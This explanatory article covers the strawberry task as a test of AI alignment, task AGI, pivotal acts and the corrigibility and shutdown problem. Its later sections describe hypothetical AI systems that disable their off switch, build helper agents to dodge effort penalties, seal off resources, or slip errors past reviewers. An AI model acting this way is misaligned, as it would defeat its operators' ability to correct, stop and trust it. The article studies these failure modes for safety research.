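# The strawberry task and other bounded tasks as tests of AI alignment

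## What is the strawberry task, and what is it meant to test?

The strawberry task is a thought experiment about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. In it, the makers of a very capable AI give it a single job: put two strawberries on a plate, identical to each other down to the cells but not the molecules, and then do nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of AI, came up with the example, and his colleague Nate Soares later put it in this form. They argue that a team able to get a powerful AI to do this, and nothing more, would already have solved most of the technical problem of building such an AI safely. When they wrote about it, neither thought the field's existing methods would enable a team to do this.

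Both men built their careers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI (2016) described itself as a Berkeley-based nonprofit doing basic research on technical questions about smarter-than-human AI. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says he began working on the subject in 2001 and describes the problem as "how to shape the preferences and behavior of a powerful artificial mind" so that it does not kill everyone. The strawberry task dates from MIRI's years of technical research. MIRI has since turned to advocating an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

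### Genies and sovereigns

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and reason across most domains at least as well as people can. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. How ambitious those intentions should be is a separate question. In a February 2018 podcast interview, transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, Harris and Yudkowsky discuss a narrow aim and an ambitious one. Yudkowsky's example of the narrow aim is an AI that cures Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world. The ambitious aim is an AI that does the right thing in general, with a happy civilisation spreading across the galaxies.

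The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals, and a genie, which carries out orders. Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on Arbital, an explanatory website. Its page *Task-directed AGI* calls the genie a task AGI and gives fairly exact conditions for which orders count as tasks. The AI must be able to finish the job within a limited region of space and time and with limited effort, and more effort must not keep producing higher-ranked outcomes. "Paint this car pink" qualifies if one pink car earns full marks, but "Have as many pink cars as possible" does not.

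Arbital lists several reasons why a safe genie might be easier to build than a safe sovereign. A genie can ask its users questions before and during the job. It needs only as much power as the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. And describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients, though still difficult, is probably simpler than describing everything people value. Even so, the page says that building a genie instead would only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One disadvantage is that whoever commands a genie faces temptation for as long as they use it, while the makers of a sovereign face it mainly during development.

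The strawberry task is about as modest an instruction as anyone could give that would still take a powerful AI to carry out.

### How the wording took shape

The strawberry example first illustrated a narrower problem: how to convey a concept to an AGI. In *Goal-concept identification*, another Arbital page, Yudkowsky (2016) used the request "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". He explicitly set aside side effects, unsafe plans such as mugging people for their strawberries, and the rest of human values, and considered only how to convey the difference between a real, edible strawberry and a plastic or poisonous one.

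Within weeks, the task included a plate. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford that May, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether someone able to specify the preferences of an arbitrarily smart agent could get it "to safely move one strawberry onto a plate". The word "safely" brought back the dangers that the Arbital page had left out. But an ordinary robot arm can move a strawberry, so this version still gave no reason for the agent to be powerful.

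MIRI's talks over the following year also discussed simple tasks, but without the strawberry example. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) listed both values and "simple tasks" as things that it is hard to point a smarter-than-human agent at. In slides adapted from that talk, Soares used the example of an enchanted broom given the job of filling a cauldron. He used the cauldron example again in a 2017 talk at Google, transcribed as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

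Yudkowsky introduced the two matching strawberries in the Harris interview. When Harris asked whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could help, Yudkowsky replied that almost all of the difficulty of alignment is already present in the task "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level". A little later, he said that ending up with the two strawberries on a plate, without destroying the universe, would be "90% of the work, if not 99%".

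That figure is a share of the work, not the odds of success. Yudkowsky gave it in conversation and did not derive it from anything. He was estimating how far narrow alignment is from ambitious alignment. By his estimate, a team that could complete the strawberry task would have perhaps a tenth of the work left, or perhaps a hundredth, before it could aim an AI at a good future for everyone.

He may not always have been so sure. In an undated exchange beneath Arbital's page on task AGI, probably older than the interview, a commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky argues with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The commenter gives better than even odds that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a genie that tries to keep its effects small. He gives some probability to another possibility, that nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, so that going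 from genie to sovereign adds "only 1% more real difficulty". By the time he spoke to Harris, he seems to have come to favor this second possibility.

The 2016 and 2018 wordings of the task contain no explicit instruction to stop. Soares included one in *A central AI alignment problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2022, where the task is to place the two strawberries on a plate "and then do nothing else". The idea behind the clause is older. Arbital defines tasks as jobs that an AI can finish, and Yudkowsky had told Harris that he worried about how long it would take to learn to build a mind that does "a particular thing and just that thing". The clause itself may well have been used earlier too, since Soares credits the whole problem to Yudkowsky, who he says had been pointing at it for quite some time.

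### The task clause by clause

Soares's version has three requirements, which work as a test only in combination. For example, a computer without power fully meets the requirement to do nothing else.

The strawberries must be identical at the cellular level so that the task requires a capable AI. Two strawberries from the same plant can share a genome and still differ in the number and position of their cells, and no grower or laboratory can produce a matched pair on demand. Yudkowsky told Harris that he chose the task because it is clearly physically possible but would force the AI to invent quite sophisticated biotechnology. The strawberries don't have to match at the molecular level, presumably to keep the task possible. Molecules in living tissue constantly move and react, so two strawberries that matched in every molecule would soon differ.

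The test requires a capable AI because a weak one can do little harm, and so will pass a test of restraint whatever its goals are. Soares imagines a team whose systems follow instructions in plain English, let designated operators remove them from games, and refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one of its systems becomes able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and its good behavior breaks down while its abilities keep growing. Whether AI development will go like that is much disputed. But anyone who takes the possibility seriously will want to test an AI that has already gone through that change, which a robot that reliably fetches coffee and then stands still has not.

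The demand for strawberries in particular tests direction, meaning whether the makers can choose the AI's goal. Yudkowsky's paperclip example is about the same problem. As he explained to Harris, he originally worried that a powerful AI would end up with a more or less random goal, and that what best satisfied it might be some tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. Retellings turned this into a story about a factory whose owners had asked for paperclips, which loses his point that the AI would pursue something nobody had asked for. Two identical strawberries are hardly more worthwhile than paperclips. They would be evidence of direction only because the makers had picked them beforehand, out of all the things a powerful AI might have made.

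Understanding the task would not be enough to meet this demand. An AI could know exactly what its makers meant by a strawberry and still pursue something else. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Harris, saying that a mind could understand goodness completely and keep making paperclips.

Then the AI has to stop. The words "do nothing else" also forbid steps that a capable AI might find convenient for making the strawberries. In examples Yudkowsky gave Harris, the AI could build further superintelligences to help, prevent anyone from shutting it down, or put giant fortresses around the plate to bring the probability that the strawberries are there as near to 1 as possible.

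According to Soares, an AI that did stop would be either corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown by its operators, or very well aligned to "a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". The notion is delicate because nobody can mean the clause literally. To make the strawberries, the AI must take matter from somewhere, use energy, run equipment and warm the room. People have a fair sense of which effects are part of the task and which would amount to doing something else, but that sense is hard to turn into a rule.

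### Why the example leaves morality out

Yudkowsky deliberately chose a task with no ethical interest. He told Harris that it does not sound like a deep moral question or a trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Much popular discussion of AI safety starts from such questions, or from Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Yudkowsky objects that every order carries some tiny chance that a human comes to harm, so a robot that put this law first would never obey anyone. His larger objection is that the difficulty does not lie in finding the right English sentence.

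Soares also thinks that working out how to aim an AGI at all is harder than working out where to aim it, and he reports that this regularly surprises people. The strawberry task removes the question of where to aim it, because everyone agrees on what should be on the plate. A team that failed the task could not blame unsettled questions in moral philosophy.

This also separates the task from proposals to have an AI learn everything people value. Soares thinks any attempt to write down the nature of goodness by hand is doomed. He would rather specify a process for finding out what humanity would want on fuller reflection, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. But he thinks even this is prohibitively difficult as a goal for the first AGI, which he expects a team to deploy under heavy time pressure. The strawberry task requires much less of the AI, which needs the concept of a strawberry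 and some way of leaving everything else alone.

It is unclear whether an AI can avoid unnecessary effects without a good grasp of human values. In an exchange on Arbital, a commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky argues that a general policy of avoiding such effects, and of telling users about any large ones in advance, should be much easier to learn than all of human values. Christiano doubts this, because he does not see how an AI could follow such a policy without being able to predict fairly well what its users would consider harmful. If he is right, the strawberry task involves more ethics than it appears to.

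### What kind of test it is

Yudkowsky brought up the strawberry task to show where he thinks the difficulty of alignment lies, not as a benchmark for developers to run on new models. Nobody has written a scoring rule for "nothing else". A worse obstacle to using the task as a benchmark is that, on Soares's account, an AI able to do the biology could also threaten the entire world more or less single-handedly. If such a system failed the test, the team running it might not survive to record the result.

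Making two matching strawberries would not protect anyone from an AI that another laboratory switches on a year later. Soares recommends giving the first AGIs simple, limited goals that would end what he calls the acute risk period, the time during which some developer could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI calls an action large enough to do this a pivotal act. The strawberry task is a harmless stand-in for a pivotal act because both require a powerful AI to invent new technology for a single limited purpose and then leave the world alone.

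## Why would one bounded task be enough to end the danger?

The case for a single decisive task starts from a forecast about timing. In an online conversation in September 2021, Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, that once someone has an AGI they could scale up to dangerous levels, there will at best be three months to two years in which very few groups have one. Those groups might all decide not to scale theirs, but others would catch up, and before long too many people would have code that would destroy the world if someone made it intelligent enough.

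If that forecast is right, restraint by the leading developers only postpones the disaster, because a single careless developer can cause it. Someone has to use the window to prevent that. Any way to do so without superhuman help would already be available today, and Yudkowsky saw none. (MIRI has since put its hopes in an agreement among the major governments, which would not rely on AI, as discussed in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.) So the first careful developer has to use its own AGI, which is also dangerous and which MIRI thinks would be very hard to align. The developer should therefore look for what Yudkowsky called the "least dangerous, most easily aligned thing-to-do-with-an-AGI" that still prevents the disaster, and align its system to do that one thing.

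On this argument, the developer only has to use its AGI to remove the deadline. People can then work with more time and fewer rivals on the ambitious version of alignment, which is to give an AGI the goal of a good future for everyone.

Ngo suggested instead using the first AGI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this a poor choice. To solve alignment, the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous subjects for a powerful mind than engineering molecular machines. He argued that a developer able to get alignment research safely out of an AGI could have used a lower level of alignment technology to do some other pivotal act first. He guessed that the first alignment method to work in practice would be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need, and 2% letting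 it think about a subject it did need without coming up with a plan that kills everyone.

Ngo said that his view depended on this point. He thought an AI that solves intellectual problems might be much safer than one that tries to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has outcomes in the world, whatever its programmers call it.

### What counts as a pivotal act

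Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The long horizon rules out actions that only improve the next few decades. In practice, MIRI's writers use the term for actions that greatly and lastingly raise the chance that humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI.

"Pivotal" used to describe any event that would decide the far future, including human extinction. Researchers then found that they had no precise way to refer only to the good ones. By late 2021 they had narrowed the word to events that secure a win or drastically raise the probability of one. The bad events are now called existential catastrophes.

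Arbital also asks readers not to stretch the term, because a loose definition would admit almost any research that academics were going to do anyway. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher prefers to write a paper she knows she can finish, perhaps on robotic trucks and unemployment. If someone objects that unemployed truckers are not an existential catastrophe, she can reply that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link may hold, but trucking jobs are one small influence among many on growth, and growth is one influence among many on relations between countries, so the paper would have very little effect on the outcome that matters.

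To show how large a pivotal act's effect must be, Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red if things go well and black if they don't. An act that changed the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. So would a card that stopped anyone from ever drawing an ace, if the result were good. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, because people would still be playing the same game with much the same odds. Dealing the cards 1% more slowly wouldn't be pivotal either.

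Nobody has said where an act becomes pivotal within the analogy's range of one to eighty percentage points, so the term "pivotal" is more useful for ruling out small contributions than for ranking large ones.

### Fifty researchers and a theorem-prover

In Arbital's most detailed example of a pivotal act, a genie can build and deploy molecular nanotechnology, but its makers have kept it from modeling human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. The genie has to work out how to build the device without simulating whole brains as test cases. Its makers then use the device to copy fifty researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, without stopping anyone from building AI.

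In one calendar year, each of the fifty would live through 10,000 subjective years, and together they would do 500,000 researcher-years of work. Even in the three months at the short end of Yudkowsky's window, each would have 2,500 years to think. These figures cover only thinking time. A one-hour experiment in an outside laboratory would feel to the researchers like a wait of nearly fourteen months. They would also have to stay sane and keep cooperating for far longer than any human group has.

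Uploading the researchers counts as pivotal because success would no longer depend on fifty people racing everyone else at the same speed, with no time to check their work. They would have centuries, although they would still have to solve alignment and might fail. The genie's contribution is also essential, since there would be no uploaded researchers without it, whereas the paper on trucks is one contribution to a large pool.

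The other extreme is an AI about as safe as its makers could hope for. They choose theorems beforehand and seal the AI off so that it can output only proofs of them in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it. Nobody reads what the AI wrote, so it has little opportunity to manipulate anyone. Its users learn only that a given theorem has a proof.

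Such an oracle might greatly advance mathematics, which bears on alignment. But Arbital describes no obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. Other developers would continue as before, and the alignment problem would remain unsolved.

MIRI would have welcomed a counterexample. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a pure theorem-prover could perform a pivotal act, without having to explain the theorems to humans, the idea would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. The best case he could construct was a joke in which aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. A shallow system that had memorized huge numbers of patterns from mathematical proofs might then be enough, though he wasn't sure even of that. He denied that helping to solve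 alignment was much like proving the ABC conjecture in this respect.

### How strawberries stand in for a pivotal act

The strawberry task requires the same kind of ability as the brain scanner, though it would protect nobody. Both need technology that no laboratory has, and neither obviously requires the AI to write AI code or predict how particular people will behave. Both are therefore the sort of engineering that Yudkowsky told Ngo was lethally dangerous, but less so than the alternatives. He has also used the example of an AI that disables all the world's AI chips to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act takes. He says he doesn't plan to do this and that other acts would be easier to align.

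Designing the scanner safely takes the same restraint as making the strawberries, since a system able to design it could also design weapons. But the strawberries only have to end up on a plate, whereas some pivotal acts would have to take place out in the world, among people and machines that the developer can't fully foresee. Yudkowsky therefore expects such acts to need much more alignment work. A pivotal act also has to change the world a good deal, so developers couldn't simply give the job to a system that made strawberries safely only by keeping all its effects tiny. A team that succeeded with strawberries would still have to find a suitable act and align the system for its details.

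### MIRI's minimal aligned AGI

MIRI (2017) reached the idea of a task AGI by working backwards in its appeal to donors at the end of 2017. It started with the best possible long-run future, which it thought people could say very little about with confidence, and kept asking what would most likely have to come before.

Humanity would need a stable period to improve its judgment and solve alignment for fully autonomous systems, or it might lock in a mistaken idea of the good. The acute risk period would have to end first, because MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under time pressure to turn out catastrophically. Ending it would take some new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have task AGIs automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". Speaking of a single task is therefore a simplification.

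MIRI called a system that could do these tasks a minimal aligned AGI. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that "minimal" referred to the system's capabilities. Some readers had taken it to mean that developers should do only the bare minimum of safety work. Developers should put as much effort as they can into safety and also leave out every ability the job doesn't require, because each extra ability is something else to align and another way to fail. A good design should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than its makers intended.

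Somebody in the discussion then asked whether a developer could leave a safety problem unsolved and run the system at a scale where the problem doesn't show up. The answer was that a developer who relies heavily on this with a first AGI is "probably in a really bad state". A system that never searches for answers to questions its makers don't want answered would be much better than one that searches and fails for lack of hardware.

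Bensinger also corrected the idea that MIRI planned to build such a system itself. MIRI had described what it would be least surprised to see happen if things turned out well. Its own research was meant to help developers choose designs that they could understand and align. In MIRI's description, the project that built the system would need tight security and a large enough lead over its rivals to spend serious time on safety. Its non-technical leaders would have to accept a decision by the technical leaders to delete the code or abort. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions.

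MIRI never explained the scheme as fully as it had promised. A reader who asked about this was told that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to write them up in a form it felt comfortable publishing. Outsiders have had to judge the argument for a pivotal act without knowing which act MIRI's leaders had in mind. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had in mind an act that would be easier to align than his public example, and that it was also well outside what politics would currently allow.

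### Could a weak system do it?

A pivotal act would be far less dangerous to attempt if a weak AI could perform it, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "there are no pivotal weak acts."

Such an act would require a system weak enough to be safe whatever its goals were, but powerful enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people can't do now, or there would be no reason to wait for the AI. Yudkowsky said that people had looked for an act like this without success, and that he saw no reason why one should exist. The other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the careful developer. Stopping them would therefore take abilities that the careful developer lacks, and weakness alone would not make a system with those abilities safe. As an example of an act that falls short, he described having GPT-4 reply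 to arguments on Twitter with good science. That might improve public debate, but it would not stop a rival laboratory six months later.

This is a strong argument against hoping to save the world with a better chatbot, but it is less conclusive about systems somewhat above human level. Some people have suggested sealing off an AI about as capable as ten of the world's best mathematicians working for twenty years, having it write a textbook on alignment, and getting experts to check the result. That would be 200 researcher-years, a tiny fraction of what the uploaded researchers would have, but perhaps enough. The plan works only if an AI can be capable enough to solve the problem without being capable enough to slip deliberate errors past the experts. Nobody has measured how capable it would have to be to do either. Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo suggests he would doubt that such a middle level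 exists, since alignment research is on his list of subjects that a dangerous mind should not be thinking about.

### The trouble with planning to do it alone

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected instead to the effects of *planning* a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he considered pivotal acts in which one AGI team uses its system to shut down every other AGI project by force, though not necessarily with violence. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated this.

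Critch accepts much of their reasoning. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably cause it. But he doesn't think it follows that the first team should stop the others itself, because he thinks that argument wrongly assumes the company has to do everything. A company on the way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

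Critch also thinks that the intention does harm years before anyone can carry it out. Other laboratories will learn of it, if only because staff change jobs, and will fear for their property and even their safety. They will race harder and take more risks to avoid being at a rival's mercy. Inside the company, a team hired for its willingness to take on the rest of the world will have trouble trusting its own new members. If the team gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Critch does not oppose emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, but he wants somebody other than the AGI developers to be responsible for them.

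Readers of Critch's essay objected to the argument from two sides. One asked why Critch had conceded that other projects would probably end in extinction. This reader argued that a leading project with a safe AGI could help people defend themselves, for instance with vaccines against engineered viruses, and could deter attacks, while its technical lead let it grow faster than its rivals. The reader later conceded that this argument had a major gap, because the time and money spent on safety might let a less cautious project overtake the leader. Others thought Critch too optimistic about institutions. One wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, where most organizations aren't worried about extinction and nobody has a way to persuade the United Nations to care. On this view, those people have made no logical error and differ from Critch because they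 expect less from governments.

Two months later Critch offered an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed with Yudkowsky that weak pivotal acts don't exist, and took this as a reason why no single institution should attempt the whole change. Many institutions could instead bring about a pivotal outcome together, one step at a time. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. Critch didn't claim that the immune system would be enough alone, or that humanity would manage the coordination.

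Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Until Critch filled in those details, nobody could tell whether the process was any gentler than an act.

Other defenders of pivotal acts add that a "safer" plan could mean one that is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, or one that makes a catastrophe from any source less likely. Spreading the work over many institutions might make each step less risky but still leave the world worse off if a careless developer finishes first.

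Yudkowsky's questions are fair, but they don't answer Critch's point about races. A company known to be planning to disable its competitors will frighten them whether or not the alternative is vague. The point is much weaker against acts that don't invade anyone's property, such as uploading fifty researchers, although rivals might find that alarming too. Critch's case is therefore strongest against pivotal acts that do invade property, and the idea of aligning an AGI for a single bounded task doesn't depend on acts of that type.

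### Gradual safety, and what happens afterwards

Some critics would drop the concept. They point to complex systems such as nuclear power plants, where a heroic intervention can occasionally prevent a disaster but most of the safety comes from many layers of protection and from stopping one failure before it leads to others. AI might become safer in a similar way. As systems grow more powerful, developers will have commercial reasons to want them aligned. Those incentives, together with better tools and professional norms, could put the world on a safer course without any event that people recognize as decisive at the time. Researchers who look only for decisive acts would neglect the small changes that add up.

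Defenders of the concept reply that even though gradual improvement solves most complicated problems, that doesn't show it will work for AI. They also object to plans that each sound helpful but, even together, would never get the world out of the acute risk period. One critic of the term agreed that it is worth asking what safe outcome a plan is supposed to reach, and said he was not claiming that developers' incentives would be sufficient.

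A badly run power plant can ruin a region, but its neighbors can learn from the accident. In Yudkowsky's forecast, one badly run AGI project kills everyone, and the number of projects keeps growing. Layers of protection could still work, but they would have to cover every developer, including those who don't want them. Anyone who expects accidents to stay survivable for a long time has much less reason to look for a pivotal act.

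A last objection applies even if the act succeeds. If an AI permanently shuts down all competing projects, the people in charge may still face pressure, from their own ranks or from politics, to launch a sovereign soon. They might have several proposals for the sovereign's goals, one with a serious flaw that nobody has noticed, and too little time to find it.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act requires a drastic rise in the probability of a win but doesn't guarantee any amount of time, so one reply was wrong to say that an act which doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal by definition. Delay alone doesn't meet the definition either. A six-year delay would be pivotal for people who have a plan that works within six years, but for others it might only postpone the disaster. The objection shows why MIRI had listed the stable period separately from the end of the acute risk period. An AI that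 finishes its task and stops can remove the competitors, but its owners must still resist giving it, or a successor, a much larger job before they know how to do so safely.

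## Why is it hard to make an AI finish a task and stop?

A developer who asks an AI for two strawberries or a brain scanner relies on it reaching a point where it has nothing left to gain. A bounded task has such a point because the AI can complete it within limits on space, time and effort. The limit on effort is the hardest to secure. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* explains that an AI may face a series of plans, each taking more effort than the last and ranking slightly higher, and would then keep moving to the next plan until its resources ran out.

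The limits apply to subgoals as well as goals, but the AI doesn't have to be passive. A commenter on the page said the name "task AI" had suggested a system with no autonomy, but a bounded AI could work for weeks without supervision.

### A finite goal for a maximizer

It is easy to write a goal that looks bounded but isn't. Suppose an AI ranks outcomes by a number, its utility, which is 1 if the two strawberries are on the plate at one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one plate at one moment, and a third strawberry would not raise the utility. Suppose also that the AI is a maximizer, which means it picks the plan with the highest expected utility. Because utility is either 1 or 0, a plan's expected utility is the probability the AI assigns to the plan working.

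The probability that the task is done never quite reaches 1. Even when the strawberries seem to be on the plate, the camera might be faulty, or the AI's memory might be wrong. Arbital makes this point about the enchanted broom, citing Cromwell's rule, the principle that a reasoner should never be completely certain of a fact about the world. The broom gets the maximum score if the cauldron is at least 90% full. Another bucket of water makes it very slightly more probable that the cauldron is that full, so the broom keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

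The same thing happens with strawberries. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Plan | Chance of success | Units of effort | Score if effort is free | Score if effort costs 0.001 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the strawberries | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.989 |
| Make them, with guards and backups | 0.9999 | 50 | 0.9999 | 0.9499 |
| Build a helper to do the job | 0.9999 | 2 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |

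If there is no penalty for effort, the AI chooses the guarded plan over the simple one, even though the guards add less than one percentage point to the chance of success. A penalty of 0.001 per unit of effort makes the simple plan score comfortably higher than the guarded one, but a plan to build a helper scores higher still. The penalty applies only to the two units of effort the AI spends building the helper, which can then put up any number of guards without lowering the AI's score.

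A larger penalty on effort would not reliably fix this. The simple plan beats this helper once the penalty exceeds 0.0099 per unit of effort, but a helper that took only one unit to build would beat the simple plan at any penalty. Above 0.99 per unit, the AI would do best by not making strawberries at all.

The designers could try to penalize the helper's effort too, but they would have to define what counts as a helper. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a chosen state. A laboratory that grows strawberries will have many thermostats, and there is no obvious line between such equipment and a second AI.

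The goal also leaves out everything that happens after the deadline. Nothing the AI does at two o'clock can change whether the strawberries were on the plate at one, so at two it has no reason to avoid wrecking the laboratory. This utility function doesn't include the instruction to "do nothing else".

### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets a threshold and doesn't look for the best one. If the threshold is a 95% chance of success, the simple plan is good enough, and adding guards to it brings no further benefit. Arbital tentatively counts a goal pursued in this way as a bounded task.

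But the guarded plan passes too, and so does the helper. The satisficer doesn't prefer these plans, as the maximizer does, but it permits them. The rule doesn't determine which permitted plan it carries out, so that could depend on the order in which it thinks of them, for example. If the designers subtracted a penalty for effort before applying the threshold, the guarded plan would narrowly fail, at 0.9499, but the helper would still pass. A satisficer that can rewrite itself could even become a maximizer, which according to Arbital would probably be an acceptable plan by the satisficer's own standard.

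A satisficer that happens to consider simple plans first might therefore get strawberries safely many times without giving its developer any assurance about the next time. Impact penalties and quantilizers are attempts to improve on satisficers. Impact penalties lower a plan's score for changing the world, and quantilizers choose at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions.

A satisficing rule for the main goal would also not be enough if some process inside the AI had no point at which its work was good enough. Arbital's example is a process that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". Similarly, an AI designing strawberries might contain a part designed to predict how cells divide as accurately as it can. More computers and experiments would nearly always improve those predictions, so the system could have a reason to keep acquiring computers and running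 experiments even after the main goal was satisfied.

### Why an AI would interfere with its off switch

Operators who can't rely on an AI to stop by itself will want to be able to stop it. Instrumental convergence makes this harder. This is the tendency of very different goals to favor the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, an idea developed by Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Even an AI that doesn't value its own survival can still resist being switched off if it is more likely to achieve its goal by continuing to run.

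In the strawberry example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the operators will switch the AI off before it finishes. The simple plan's chance of success falls from 0.99 to about 0.98. If the AI can disable the switch with one more unit of effort, its chance of success returns to 0.99, and its score after the penalty for effort rises from 0.979 to 0.988. Even once the strawberries are on the plate, a maximizer has a small reason to keep running, because it can check them again.

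*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an environment that Alexander Turner and colleagues used to try to make this tendency precise. An agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down permanently. Each room gives access to further states, but shutdown doesn't. For most goals, the best outcome requires entering one of the rooms, so an agent that is good at pursuing its goal will usually avoid shutdown. But a result about most goals doesn't settle what happens with a carefully chosen one. The paper also notes that the argument implies catastrophe only if the agent sees disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown.

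*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies similar reasoning to agents that have been trained. The agent is in a new situation and can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or move to other new states, some of which it can visit repeatedly. If it has learned a reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the rewards for shutting down and for one of the repeatable states produces another function that fits the training equally well. Under this second function, shutting down is a mistake if the agent cares enough about the future. So if training is equally likely to produce any function that fits, the chance that the agent will shut down is at most one half, and it falls as the number of repeatable states grows.

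If that assumption held for real systems, seeing an AI stop when told to in training would be very weak evidence that it would stop after making strawberries. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds the assumption implausible. Somebody who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. He argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. He also objects to the informal argument for instrumental convergence. An AI may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect human wishes, it may accept shutdown even though staying on would help with the others.

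These are good objections to treating resistance as inevitable. But Thorstad asks whether it is hard to build a competent AI that will shut down when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. The strawberry task demands more, because an AI could meet that standard and still leave armed guards around the plate.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to build an AI with no incentive to resist correction or shutdown. They called an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and keeps itself correctable as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

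Soares and colleagues were not satisfied with penalizing the AI for deception or for blocking its off switch. An AI that still had something to gain from misleading people would search for ways to do it that fell outside the programmers' definition of deception. Even if the programmers expected that search to fail, they would have built a machine that was looking for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that would burn the bread, so that it fights the heating coil.

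They then studied a small piece of the problem, in which the AI acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI has a normal goal and a separate goal that rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine these into one utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
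3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest combination uses the normal goal when the button is unpressed and the shutdown goal when someone has pressed it. This works only if the two are worth the same to the AI. If finishing the strawberries is worth 0.99 and shutting down is worth 0.5, the AI will use resources to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 2, it will have an incentive to get someone to press the button, and might do something harmful to make sure of it.

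Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong had developed, keeps the two values equal by adding a correction to the shutdown score. For each first action *a*, the correction is

*f(a)* = E[normal score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*],

where E means the average the AI expects. The first term compensates the AI for what it loses by shutting down, and the second cancels what it would otherwise gain. The AI then expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, and it won't give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when someone does press, because the correction is the same whatever it does next.

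But an AI built this way has no incentive to make sure its creations can be shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the button would take a little extra work, and the AI won't do it, because the correction fully offsets any penalty, however large, that the shutdown goal assigns to machines that keep running. A strawberry-making AI of this kind would switch itself off on command but might leave its helper running.

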